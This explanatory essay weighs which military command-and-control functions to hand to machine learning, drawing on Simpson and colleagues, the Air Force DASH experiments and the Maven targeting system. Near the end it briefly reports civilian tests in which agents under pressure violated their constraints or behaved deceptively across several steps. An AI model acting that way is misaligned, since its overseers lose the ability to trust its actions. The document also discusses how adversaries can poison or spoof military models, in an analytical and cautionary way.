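# Deciding which command and control functions to give to machine learning in high-intensity war

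## What does a command system do, and what is being divided between people and machines?

Command and control (C2) is the exercise of authority over assigned forces, together with the people, procedures and equipment that make it possible. A platoon leader does it with a radio and a map, but a whole theatre of war requires a headquarters of hundreds of people, who collect reports, work out what is happening, draw up plans, pick one, issue orders and watch the results. Armed forces are handing parts of this work to machine learning, software that derives its behaviour from examples, mainly for speed. How much to hand over is a design question. When the opposing forces are large and capable, a wrong answer could destroy a country's army or start a war that nobody intended.

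In *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021) use "command and control" only for the theatre level, where commanders allocate forces to military objectives, and exclude the control of single vehicles and small units. They say that to do it well, commanders must know when battle is a proportionate response and how a military act will affect the aims of the whole government. In *Agility, Automation, and Autonomy*, the American operations researcher David Alberts (2017) divides the work into stating intent, setting priorities and constraints, and assigning responsibilities, tasks, decisions, information and resources. Decisions are the important item on that list, because a commander can assign the right to make them to a machine as well as to a person.

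### An air headquarters and five of its functions

A function is a separable piece of command work, such as sorting incoming reports. Somebody or something still has to do that work after a reorganisation. Jensen, in *Modelling Command and Control in Networks*, argues that a theory of command and control has to be a theory of functions if it is to be used to design or evaluate command systems. Function allocation means deciding which functions people perform, which machines perform, and which they share.

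Take a fictional air headquarters that runs a coalition's aircraft, airfields and missile-defence batteries in one theatre. Five of its functions, all adapted from cases that Simpson and colleagues mention, differ a good deal in tempo and in what hangs on them:

- **Sorting sensor reports.** Radar tracks, video, photographs and documents arrive faster than the staff can read them. Sorting attaches a label to each (fighter, airliner, decoy, unknown) and passes on the ones that matter.
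- **Scheduling airlift.** Transport aircraft are scarce. The schedule settles which cargo goes first, in which aircraft and by which route, and someone has to check each load against its paperwork.
- **Drafting courses of action.** A course of action is a candidate plan put to a commander. The draft draws on the enemy's location, the coalition's own positions and the number of units on each side.
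- **Engaging incoming missiles.** With a volley in the air, the headquarters has to match interceptors to missiles and fire them, in minutes at best.
- **Approving a long-range strike on another state.** Here the headquarters decides whether to hit a target on foreign soil, knowing that the other government may answer with something worse.

### From Boyd's loop to Brehmer's

Most accounts of how command functions fit together start with John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described any contest as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. In the diagram in Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, orientation takes in cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience, new information, and the work of analysis and synthesis. Boyd labelled the decision a hypothesis and the action a test of it, and the results feed back into observation. Arrows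 marked "implicit guidance and control" show that orientation can also steer observation and action directly, without an explicit decision.

As Simpson and colleagues summarise the theory, if two opponents are otherwise equal, the one who completes the loop faster wins, because the slower side can no longer respond in time and its organisation falls apart. *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (2025), a policy note from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), follows the idea into network-centric warfare, the American and NATO approach that from the mid-1990s combined shared information with precision weapons to shorten decision cycles. INFORMS's *OODA Loop* (2010) points out that "the shorter OODA loop always wins" over-simplifies Boyd. The advantage of speed depends on the opponents being otherwise equal, and a staff with a bad orientation will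 make its mistakes sooner if it cycles faster.

The loop's second problem matters more to a designer. Simpson and colleagues accept the loop as a theory of winning and losing but find it not detailed enough for designing a headquarters. They therefore turn to the dynamic OODA loop, which the Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer published in 2005 and which makes each function of command explicit. In the air headquarters, a cycle would run roughly as follows. The commander receives a mission and forms a command concept, a broad idea of how to accomplish it that fits the nation's aims. Sensors and units send in reports. Sense-making turns those reports into an account of what is happening. Planners work out who must do what and when, the commander decides and issues orders, and aircraft carry them out. Reports of the results come back, and the cycle starts again unless the commander has reason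 to stop.

Brehmer's additions each fill a gap in Boyd's loop. Planning is included because a headquarters, unlike a lone pilot, must get a hundred aircraft to the right places together, and most of the staff's work goes into that. Exit criteria are the conditions for leaving the loop, for instance that the force has accomplished its mission or can no longer do so. Boyd's diagram has none, and a command system without them can keep fighting after it no longer has a reason to.

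Delays are the addition that bears most directly on automation. *Agility Advantage*, a 2011 book that Alberts wrote for the US Defense Department's Command and Control Research Program, splits response time into the time to detect a change, to decide, to act, and to obtain the desired effect. Suppose that for a bombed runway these take 20, 30, 40 and 90 minutes (the figures are invented). Cutting the decision to one minute shortens the whole response from 180 minutes to 151, or by 16 per cent. A staff that can decide every minute but sees results only after an hour and a half will also be tempted to issue new orders before it knows what the old ones did. Brehmer wanted delays in the model so that it would describe real command, and leaving them out makes speed of decision look like the whole aim.

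### Agility, and why speed is only one part of it

A command system needs what is usually called agility, rather than speed alone. The DoD CCRP book defines agility as "the ability to successfully effect, cope with, and/or exploit changes in circumstances". Alberts started with only "cope with". He added the other verbs because audiences kept taking agility to be purely reactive, whereas an agile force may also prevent a change, cause one, or profit from it. The standard is satisfactory performance, not necessarily the best possible.

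Alberts divides agility into six parts, each of which answers a different kind of trouble.

| Part of agility | When a force needs it | In the air headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Time is short | Staff reroute transports before the aircraft run low on fuel |
| Versatility | The task itself changes | Airlift planners who were moving ammunition must evacuate civilians |
| Flexibility | The preferred method fails | Orders go out by telephone when the data link is down |
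| Resilience | The enemy or an accident destroys a capability | A reserve operations room takes over from a bombed one |
| Innovativeness | No known method works | Crews devise a tactic against an unfamiliar drone |
| Adaptability | The organisation does not suit the task | Headquarters passes decisions down to the airfields |

Responsiveness is unusual among the six because a system may not need to react at all within its operating envelope, the conditions it was built for. For example, a network with room for 50% more traffic can absorb a surge without anyone intervening. Outside the envelope, somebody has to notice, decide and act, and timeliness matters a great deal. But the DoD CCRP book states explicitly that responsiveness is necessary but not sufficient. Responding quickly helps only if the force has an effective action it can take.

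A faster system can therefore be less agile. In *Agility Quotient (AQ)*, Alberts proposes listing the missions and circumstances a force might meet, judging which it could handle successfully, and summing the outcomes. Suppose an airlift operation could face ten equally likely conditions, ranging from a quiet day to the loss of half the airfields. A program that reschedules in two minutes but needs live data from every airfield succeeds in four of them, for a score of 0.4. A team that takes forty minutes but can work from telephoned reports succeeds in seven, for a score of 0.7. These numbers are made up, and Alberts warns that any real list of scenarios will reflect the preconceptions and groupthink of the people who draw it up, but a system that gains speed by working in fewer conditions can still score lower.

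Automation can cause this narrowing. Alberts argues that automating a task means delegating decision rights, which constrains the commander in ways that militaries have not clearly recognised. Simpson and colleagues similarly argue that a headquarters optimised for one objective, usually response time, becomes more responsive but less flexible and resilient.

Military history offers examples but not proof. *C2 by Design* (Alberts, Conley and colleagues, 2015) contrasts Nelson at Trafalgar with the German high command in 1914. Nelson expected smoke and confusion to defeat his signal flags, so he gave his captains wide authority and one simple instruction, to lay their ships alongside the enemy's. The German leadership kept to a method of command that assumed its armies shared a common picture of events, which they did not, and the French and British escaped defeat in the Battle of the Frontiers.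 The handbook adds that other factors contributed. It is easy to pick a famous victory and find agility in it, and Alberts concedes elsewhere that forces sometimes succeed in spite of themselves.

### What machine learning changes

Command software is much older than machine learning. In a traditional "expert system", programmers consult specialists and write down rules, such as "if an aircraft without a transponder crosses this line above a certain speed, raise an alarm". These rules are easy to read, but they fail when conditions change and nobody updates them. In machine learning, a designer supplies examples and a training procedure, which adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs fit the examples. The large language models behind chatbots are trained in the same way, on a vastly larger scale.

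Simpson and colleagues give a deliberately simple case. Every past observation of the enemy becomes a point in a space whose axes are measured quantities, and the points fall into four clusters, which a designer has labelled with four kinds of enemy behaviour. When a new observation *x* arrives, the program measures its straight-line distance to each cluster, say to the cluster's centre *c*, and returns the label *k* of the nearest:

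label(*x*) = the *k* that minimises ‖*x* − *c*ₖ‖

If the nearest cluster is the one for attacks, the output is "probable attack". Real models draw more complicated boundaries in spaces with far more dimensions, so they can outperform hand-written rules on messy data. The simple formula always returns one of the four labels unless the designer adds a cut-off distance. This matters in war because an enemy move unlike any of the examples would get the label of the nearest cluster.

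### Four stages and four degrees of control

Any function has four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing, and acting on the choice. In missile defence, the radar picks up an object, software estimates its path and probable target, a person or machine assigns an interceptor, and a battery launches it. Asking whether a machine should schedule airlift is too coarse because it treats the four stages of scheduling as one. The four-stage scheme comes from human-factors research by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who proposed it in 2000 along with a ten-level scale of automation. For most purposes, four degrees of machine control are enough: a machine may inform, recommend, act unless a person vetoes, or act alone.

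The degree can differ from stage to stage within a single function. For airlift, the possibilities look like this.

| Stage | Inform | Recommend | Act unless vetoed | Act alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Displays the airfield reports that staff ask for | Suggests which airfields to query | Sends queries after a pause unless staff stop them | Sends queries |
| Analysing | Displays fuel and stock levels | Offers a forecast of shortages for staff to accept | Enters the forecast in the shared picture unless staff correct it | Enters the forecast with no review |
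| Choosing | Lists feasible schedules | Puts one schedule forward | Adopts a schedule at a deadline unless staff object | Adopts a schedule |
| Acting | Shows which orders are unsent | Drafts orders for signature | Sends orders at a deadline unless staff hold them | Sends orders |

With four degrees at each of four stages, one function has 4⁴ = 256 possible arrangements, and five functions together have 256⁵, or about 1.1 trillion. Many of these are impractical, but designers cannot try them all, so they need principles. The total covers only static allocations, which stay fixed once the system is in service, and not adaptive ones, which change during the mission.

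The stages also affect one another. A commander may be free to choose among three plans, but if software assembled the picture of the situation, it has already shaped much of that choice. Simpson and colleagues call this a transfer of risk to the machine's sense-making.

### The problem as Simpson and colleagues put it

In their 2021 paper, Simpson and colleagues challenge the assumptions in the military literature that making each part of a command system more efficient makes the whole more agile, and that future systems will improve with as little human input as possible. They argue that designers should instead decide where to place AI in the system so as to "minimise risk from catastrophic failure but maximise gains to the system". They also propose a programme of deliberate stress meant to make the system "antifragile", Nassim Taleb's word for things that improve under shocks.

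A catastrophic failure is one from which there is no recovery, such as the loss of the force or an unintended war. The two halves of the task conflict because the delegation that saves the most time also tends to remove the most opportunities to catch an error. Let *a* stand for an allocation, *G*(*a*) for its expected gain and *P*(*a*) for the probability that it leads to catastrophe. The designer could choose the allocation that maximises *G*(*a*) − *λP*(*a*), where *λ* is the weight given to a catastrophe, or the one that maximises *G*(*a*) while keeping *P*(*a*) below some ceiling. Simpson and colleagues do not choose between these versions and supply no numbers for either. Their argument is conceptual and is not backed by a trial or a simulation. It poses the problem well, but other evidence is needed to show that a given allocation solves it.

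### What high-intensity war adds

Airlines and hospitals also give some functions to machines. Deciding which ones to give is harder in several ways in high-intensity conflict, meaning large-scale war between capable armed forces.

Time pressure affects some command functions more than others. Simpson and colleagues compare defending against a volley of hypersonic missiles, where speed matters more than strategic context, with approving a hypersonic attack, where the priority is reversed. The same headquarters could face both decisions in the same hour. A division of work between people and machines that functions with a full staff and every radar running also has to work, or at least fail safely, after the enemy has killed some of the staff and destroyed some of the radars.

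Jamming and cyberattack cut the links that carry reports in and orders out. Alberts adds that cyber defences also restrict a force's own systems, and that when a different way of exercising command has replaced the one commanders chose, they usually believe theirs is still working as designed. His evidence is case studies and anecdote, so this is a plausible warning more than a measured effect. If he is right, a headquarters may not notice that the conditions for a particular division of work no longer hold.

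The opponent is also trying to make the system fail. Simpson and colleagues expect the enemy to look for the largest shock he can deliver, and they point out that a force will have orders of magnitude more data about itself than about him. He can also falsify the scarce data about him with decoys, false signals or a few weeks of misleading routine.

The last difficulty, the lack of data from future wars, is the worst for machine learning. Simpson and colleagues doubt that data from past wars is a good substitute. Designers can write examples by hand, alter real ones or run simulations, but each method builds in their beliefs about how the enemy will fight. This affects some functions more than others. A simulation of a missile in flight can rely on known physics, but no equation describes how a foreign cabinet will react to a strike on its territory. Simpson and colleagues cite a 2020 RAND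 study by Zhang and others, which warns that algorithms trained on simulations of that kind may be "effectively useless". Human commanders have not seen the next war either, and Simpson and colleagues admit that the lessons of military history can hinder their thinking about a new one.

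## What does automating a command function gain?

A headquarters that automates a function could work faster, read more of the data it collects, compare more plans, need fewer staff, or keep working after an attack has killed some of its staff and cut its communications. Each gain needs its own evidence, since a tool can deliver one without the others. The best figures are for speed. Figures for continuing to work after an attack are very hard to find, although that gain would matter a great deal in high-intensity war.

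### Speed, options and errors in the DASH experiments

The most direct comparison of people and machines comes from a series of US Air Force events called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each event, software teams from industry and the Air Force spend two weeks building tools for one narrow function. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, then try the tools in simulated combat. The Air Force claimed that the first event's tools made the work seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

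DASH 2, held in July 2025, tested tools that recommend the best available weapon for an already identified target. Crews worked first without the tools and then with them. The size of the speed-up depends on what one counts. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, says that the tools made recommendations sixteen times faster and produced thirty times as many. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that human staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software wrote ten in roughly eight seconds. By his figures, the software was 120 times faster per batch and, as Breaking Defense calculated, 400 times faster per plan.

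The accounts also differ on accuracy. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, an article from the service's public-affairs staff, describes the software as "on par with human performance". Claude said that not all the machine plans were viable. Their mistakes were subtle, such as overlooking which sensor suits the weather. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts Claude's measured tone with the enthusiasm of the press release. Both accounts could be true, because people make mistakes too, but "on par" does not indicate how many either makes. One company's recommendations were valid only about 70 per cent of the time. The claim that a single fix would have raised this above 90 per cent is a projection.

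The number of options is a poor measure of their value. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Checking one company's solutions within that hour would leave 0.6 seconds for each. In practice a crew looks at the top of the list, so the benefit depends on how well the software ranks the options. Variety probably helps more than volume, because the software may suggest an option the crew would overlook. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger.

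DASH 3, in September 2025, moved on to courses of action. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had an hour for problems such as planning an airstrike, diverting aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans met that standard.

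The machines' lead in both quality and speed was large, but the experiment's design favoured them. Ohlund himself explains much of this in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the crews under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People had to absorb about 20 pages of new documents and often forgot or misremembered them. The company behind the 97 per cent figure had cleaned every spreadsheet and translated every narrative into a form its software could use. The one-minute figure excludes this work.

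The comparison has other weaknesses. It sets the best of several tools against the average crew, and a tool chosen because it scored highest will tend to do a little worse next time. The simulation also could not fully represent weather, which had caused problems for the DASH 2 tools, so organisers added airfield closures and delays by hand. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives the number of plans scored. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the machine plans as "about 80% solutions", so staff still had to finish them.

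DASH 3 is decent evidence that a well-prepared tool can plan better than a crew working outside its speciality, as crews might well have to in a real war. It does not show how the tool would compare with a practised crew on its normal mission. Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

In May 2026 the Air Force chained three tools. The first recommended what could be done about a target, the second ranked weapons for each possible action, and the third added the supporting forces the plan would need. Captain Adam Sochia says that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and that with the tools it finished five or six (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). His team had also had a week's practice, which may explain some of the gain. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysts were still working through the data (*Air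 Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). All these figures come from the service developing the tools and need independent replication.

### Fewer staff, and more of the data read

The best-known figure on staffing comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters that specialises in rapid deployment. It used a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon to develop the Maven Smart System, software that covers most of the steps from detecting a target to striking it. Image-recognition models highlight possible targets in satellite and drone pictures for analysts to review. The software then passes a request up the chain of command, sends an approved target to a firing unit, and stores the damage assessment.

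*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that the corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's US targeting cell, which had more than 2,000.

There is some reason to doubt the hundredfold saving. Probasco's team interviewed people who had built or used the system and attended one development exercise, but did not run a trial or define the "performance" that the two cells shared. The study compares an exercise with a war, with twenty years of ordinary computing advances between them. Some of the saving must come from replacing manual paperwork and giving soldiers direct access to satellite data, which would have saved labor even without machine learning. The count of 20 also excludes the engineers from at least 21 companies who kept revising the software in 90-day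 cycles. Even a tenfold saving, though, would let 200 people do the work of 2,000.

Army leaders now hope to reach 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. At that rate, 20 people could give each decision an average of 72 seconds of one person's time, which may be too little to review it closely.

Automation helps with the volume of data partly because machines can process material that nobody would otherwise look at. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from a Washington think tank, repeats a satellite company's estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, recalled that analysts had spent 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it. By 2024 the version of Maven at US Central Command, which runs American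 operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

In earlier tests Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the corps's human analysts, and it did worse outside the desert landscapes that dominated its training images. It is still useful for footage that nobody would otherwise have watched, provided that an analyst checks the result before anyone acts on it. Using it in place of a trained analyst reduces accuracy.

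### Working through an attack

The argument that automation helps command posts survive is mostly inference. A staff of twenty can hide in a few vehicles, unlike a staff of two thousand. A small staff is also easier to duplicate, so a second one can take over. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* claims that Maven's tools reduce the bandwidth a corps uses, which would help when the enemy is jamming its links.

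But the smaller cell depends on more equipment that it does not control. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that Amazon Web Services hosts the system. A staff of 20 that loses its link to the data may be worse off than a staff of 2,000 with maps and telephones, because 20 people are too few to do the work by hand. An experiment could settle this by comparing an automated cell with a conventional one after cutting the links and removing a third of the staff. The Air Force's accounts of DASH 2, DASH 3 and the 2026 chained event do not describe such a test.

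A supplier can also interrupt the service. CSIS recounts that Maven's language-model features ran on Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic refused contract terms that would have removed its limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which required contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon products, and Anthropic went to court. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, conceded that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that connecting a replacement to classified networks takes a lot of work.

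### What armed forces are fielding

The American strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force, which Military Times summarises as redesigning military workflows and concepts of operation around what AI can currently do. In March, a memo by the deputy secretary of defence made Maven a programme of record, a formally approved acquisition with its own place in the budget. The Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system for 2027. CSIS estimates that Maven has about 80,000 users, extrapolating from 20,000 in May 2025 using the contractor's claim that the number doubles every six months. NATO allies also use Maven.

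Agent Network followed in June 2026. Its "agents" are programs that carry out tasks with several steps on a user's behalf. According to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), they will continuously scan intelligence feeds and operational networks and turn the findings into options for commanders. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* names US Pacific Command and US Southern Command among the partners. (The Department of War is the Defense Department under its new name.)

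The announcement states that Agent Network does not select targets autonomously. According to their official descriptions, both systems inform and recommend, which are the two lowest degrees of machine control. The department also promises rigorous testing. But Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and doubt that present methods can show how such agents will behave once in service.

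Operation Epic Fury, the war that the United States began against Iran on 28 February 2026, was the first large test of Maven in combat. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that AI could "turn processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days into seconds". Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force special operations, credited an AI tool with having "saved a lot of aircraft" (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told a congressional commission that AI had compressed decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. All three were in a position to know something, but none of their statements includes a baseline or a count.

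The reported speed-ups are no better supported. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. It also cites an anonymous official, from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, who credited image recognition with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain. *Humanity's Last Order* (Lacey, 2026), an essay in *Small Wars Journal*, links to the same book but reverses the two figures.

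There is no public figure for the accuracy of strikes in this war. On the first day, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. US military investigators thought that American forces were probably responsible. When witnesses discussed the strike before the commission, the Pentagon had not released its findings, and it was not publicly known whether AI had played any part. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment asked whether the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes at all. Without that verification, a tenfold rise in targets struck could mean ten times as many useful strikes or many more mistaken ones.

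### What a faster step does for the whole cycle

Suppose a headquarters takes 100 minutes from first report to finished action, and planning takes 60 of them. If new software makes planning ten times faster, planning takes 6 minutes. The other 40 minutes are unchanged, so the whole cycle takes 46 minutes and is a little more than twice as fast.

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If a step takes up a fraction *f* of the original time *T*, and software makes that step *s* times faster, the new total is

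*T*′ = *T* × (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

For a cycle of 100 minutes the formula gives these totals:

| Share of the cycle that software speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 85 min | 73 min | 70 min |
| 60% | 70 min | 46 min | 40 min |
| 97% | 51.5 min | 12.7 min | 3 min |

The gain from automating a step depends more on how much of the total time that step takes than on how capable the tool is. If Cukor is right that analysts spent 97 per cent of their time assembling data, a fairly crude program that collects the data would do more for analysis than a brilliant one that analyses it. The same reasoning applies to the DASH 3 result, because generating courses of action is one of 13 steps that the Air Force lists for producing a plan it can carry out. If the 13 steps took equal time, which they surely do not, doing one of them instantly would shorten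 the whole process by under 8 per cent.

Air tasking and ammunition resupply show the same thing at a larger scale. The US military plans its daily air sorties on a 72-hour cycle that is decades old. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* argues from case studies that decision-support software could shorten this cycle and speed up ammunition resupply with fewer people. Nobody has measured either gain. CSET found that the main obstacle was access to data, much of which sits in individual units' PowerPoint slides and home-made spreadsheets. If a scheduling program runs in two seconds but has to wait six hours for a squadron's spreadsheet, making the program faster barely shortens the cycle.

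Once software removes one bottleneck, another limits the pace of strikes. Lacey reports more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, compared with more than 1,000 targets on the first day. Strikes and targets are not quite the same unit, and any air campaign opens with a prepared list. But if Maven could process 1,000 targets in a day, the supply of aircraft, munitions, or targets worth hitting probably set the pace for most of the war.

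### Must a force automate because its enemy will?

The argument from enemy speed is that the quicker side wins, machines are quicker than people, and the enemy will use machines, so a force that keeps people in its decisions will be beaten. Lacey says that a military that insists on keeping humans "in the loop" (approving each action), or even "on the loop" (supervising with the power to stop it), "will lose". His argument is about a future force, because it depends on artificial general intelligence (AI that performs every cognitive task at least as well as people do), which he expects by 2035 at the latest. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* makes the more moderate claim that frontier AI lets a state understand the battlefield better and act on that understanding sooner.

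Some fights are races between two command systems. When two artillery forces are hunting for each other, whichever finds, decides and fires first destroys the other's guns, and even a small lead can settle the fight. Command can also be too slow against ordinary opponents. Beckett, a US Air Force officer, concluded that the deliberate (planned and staffed) targeting cycle had fallen behind the pace of the low-intensity campaign against Islamic State.

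In missile defence, automating the decision to intercept can make it fast enough to stop the missile. In an invented example, a missile will land in eight minutes, the radar needs two minutes to track it, and an interceptor needs three to reach it, which leaves three minutes to choose. A staff that needs five minutes will always be too late, while software that needs five seconds will always be in time. The case for automation here is very strong, and it would be just as strong if the enemy's headquarters were slow, because the missiles would fly at the same speed. Cutting the software's time from five seconds to half a second would add little, because it only has to decide within the three minutes, whatever the speed of the enemy's software.

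Elsewhere, supply and accuracy can matter more than speed. Let *r* be the number of targets a staff can process in a day, *w* the number it has weapons for, and *p* the share of targets that it identifies correctly. The number of correct strikes per day is then

*c* = *p* × min(*r*, *w*)

Speed is worth most to a well-supplied force with plenty of real targets, and both conditions tend to weaken as a long war uses up ammunition. Suppose two sides each have weapons for 300 strikes a day. One processes 1,000 targets and gets 70 per cent right, so it makes 210 correct strikes and 90 wrong ones. The other processes only 300 but gets 90 per cent right, so it makes more correct strikes, 270, and only 30 wrong ones. If both had weapons for 2,000 strikes, the faster side would make 700 correct strikes to the slower side's 270, but also 300 wrong strikes to its 30.

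The argument also assumes that the enemy's automation works. A rival who automates a function too early may act quickly on a mistaken assessment. The right response is to deceive him, because copying him would reproduce the same weakness. If his automation works well, the response should address the function in which he has gained an advantage. A rival's faster missile defence, for example, is no reason to automate the approval of strikes on foreign soil.

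For that last function, deciding faster than the enemy rarely matters. A government that takes an extra hour to decide on a strike may lose a fleeting target, but if it decides in seconds, it loses the hour in which a diplomat might have called back. Two forces that both respond in seconds could escalate before either cabinet has met. Automating lower-level functions can even allow more time for such decisions. The headquarters that cut its planning from 60 minutes to 6 could give its commander the extra 54 minutes to think instead of issuing its orders earlier.

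## How does an error in one function become a catastrophe?

Staff in a busy headquarters make mistakes every hour, and most do no lasting harm. For example, a clerk enters the wrong runway, a pilot queries it, and the clerk corrects the entry. An error can become a catastrophe when nobody notices it or nobody can act in time. Five mechanisms make this more likely when software does the work. A model may report high confidence even in a situation unlike its training examples (distribution shift). The enemy may feed it false signs. Every later plan may rest on a mistaken account of the situation. Every copy of a program may make the same mistake at once. Software may also do harm before anyone can intervene.

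### High confidence in an unfamiliar situation

The nearest-cluster program described earlier labels even the strangest observation, and it can do so with high confidence. Simpson and colleagues suggest deriving a likelihood by comparing a new point's distance from one cluster with its distances from the others. Take an invented program with one input, the volume of enemy radio traffic, on a scale where past exercises centre on 0 and past preparations for an attack centre on 4. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the distances from a new reading to those two centres, a common formula for the program's confidence that it is seeing an exercise is

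*p*(exercise) = e^(−*d*₁²/2) / (e^(−*d*₁²/2) + e^(−*d*₂²/2))

An ordinary reading of 1 gives 98 per cent confidence in "exercise". Suppose the enemy prepares an attack under almost complete radio silence, and the reading is −10, far from every past example. Its distances from the two clusters are 10 and 14, and the program outputs "exercise" with a confidence that rounds to 100 per cent. The formula only compares the two distances with each other, so the confidence can rise as the reading moves away from both clusters. Much larger classifiers that convert scores to percentages in a similar way can also fail like this.

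Simpson and colleagues use Taleb's term "Platonic fold" for the gap between a model and the world. Every model leaves out detail to stay manageable, and in a complex environment some of that detail matters. Events can then occur that fit none of the model's categories. Situations that call for different decisions can also look identical in the variables the model measures. For example, a column of lorries carrying shells may have the same length, speed and heat signature as one carrying refugees.

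They also ask whether a headquarters should automate deadly force based on a prediction with 99 per cent confidence, if the remaining 1 per cent could have irreversible consequences. The Platonic fold makes this question harder because the 99 per cent describes, at best, how the model performs on cases like its training examples, and the outbreak of a major war is unlikely to resemble them.

Current language models and agents also struggle when circumstances change, although the evidence comes from civilian tests. Richard and colleagues cite benchmarks that change the user's goal halfway through a conversation. Models with a high overall success rate could still recover poorly or take a long time to adapt. Other tests pressured agents to achieve a result, and many leading models violated their constraints or behaved deceptively over several steps. Newer generations were not reliably safer.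 Richard and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and caution that such findings remain untested in command and control.

### Why retraining and synthetic data leave the gap open

The usual remedy for distribution shift is to retrain often. While one model is in use, engineers train its replacement on the latest data. With enough varied data, this can keep a model accurate when conditions change slowly. For example, if the enemy repaints its vehicles white for winter, training on last week's images will help a good deal.

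Retraining cannot supply a variable that nobody measures, so a model with no information about what lorries carry will not learn it from another million lorries. An event must also happen before it can enter the data, so even a model retrained every night would have no data from the day a surprise attack began. The rare events that such a model misses are the ones theatre command cares about most. Simpson and colleagues warn that engineers can keep rapidly updating a model that remains inaccurate, while nothing in the system shows that its data has degraded.

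Each update also weakens the evidence from earlier tests, because testers examined a different model. With agents, that evidence can weaken even without an update. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent's memory, tools and instructions can alter its behaviour while the version number stays the same. The official records will then show an unchanged system with a valid test result.

Synthetic data, which is invented, altered or simulated, does not close the gap either. Simpson and colleagues regard it as the only realistic way to train a model for high-intensity war. But a highly detailed simulation is very difficult to validate and prepares the model for a narrow set of scenarios, while a more abstract one still reflects its makers' beliefs about the enemy.

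Suppose the designers are sure that the enemy will open with missile strikes on airfields. Every simulated war used to train the model then starts that way, so a million simulated wars provide no more evidence for the belief than one does. If the enemy instead sinks merchant ships in the harbour entrances, the model will probably misclassify the move. Testing the model in the same simulator would not reveal the problem, because the tests rest on the same assumption as the training. Stress tests can add scenarios, but only ones the simulator can represent.

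### Deception aimed at the model

An enemy can also cause distribution shift on purpose. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped establish American policy on autonomous weapons, examined the potential for catastrophic accidents with weapons that choose their own targets. *Report Cites Dangers of Autonomous Weapons* (Markoff, 2016) describes his argument that such weapons could prove uncontrollable in real conditions, where they are vulnerable to design failure, hacking, spoofing and manipulation.

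Frequent retraining can even help an enemy deceive the model. Suppose the records contain five build-ups of troops near a border, one of which ended in an attack. A simple model puts the chance of an attack after a build-up at 20 per cent. The enemy then masses troops twenty more times and sends them home each time. After retraining on all 25 cases, the model's estimate falls to 4 per cent, and the enemy can then launch the real attack. The estimate is misleading even though every record is accurate and the model fits them correctly. Human analysts have fallen for this kind of deception too, but they can at least ask why the enemy is using so much fuel.

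A model is easier to deceive when it has less data. A few false records can shift an estimate based on five cases but would have little effect on one based on five million. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) says that a model's predictions tend to deteriorate when data is sparse, as it is for nuclear war, or when data has been poisoned or manipulated.

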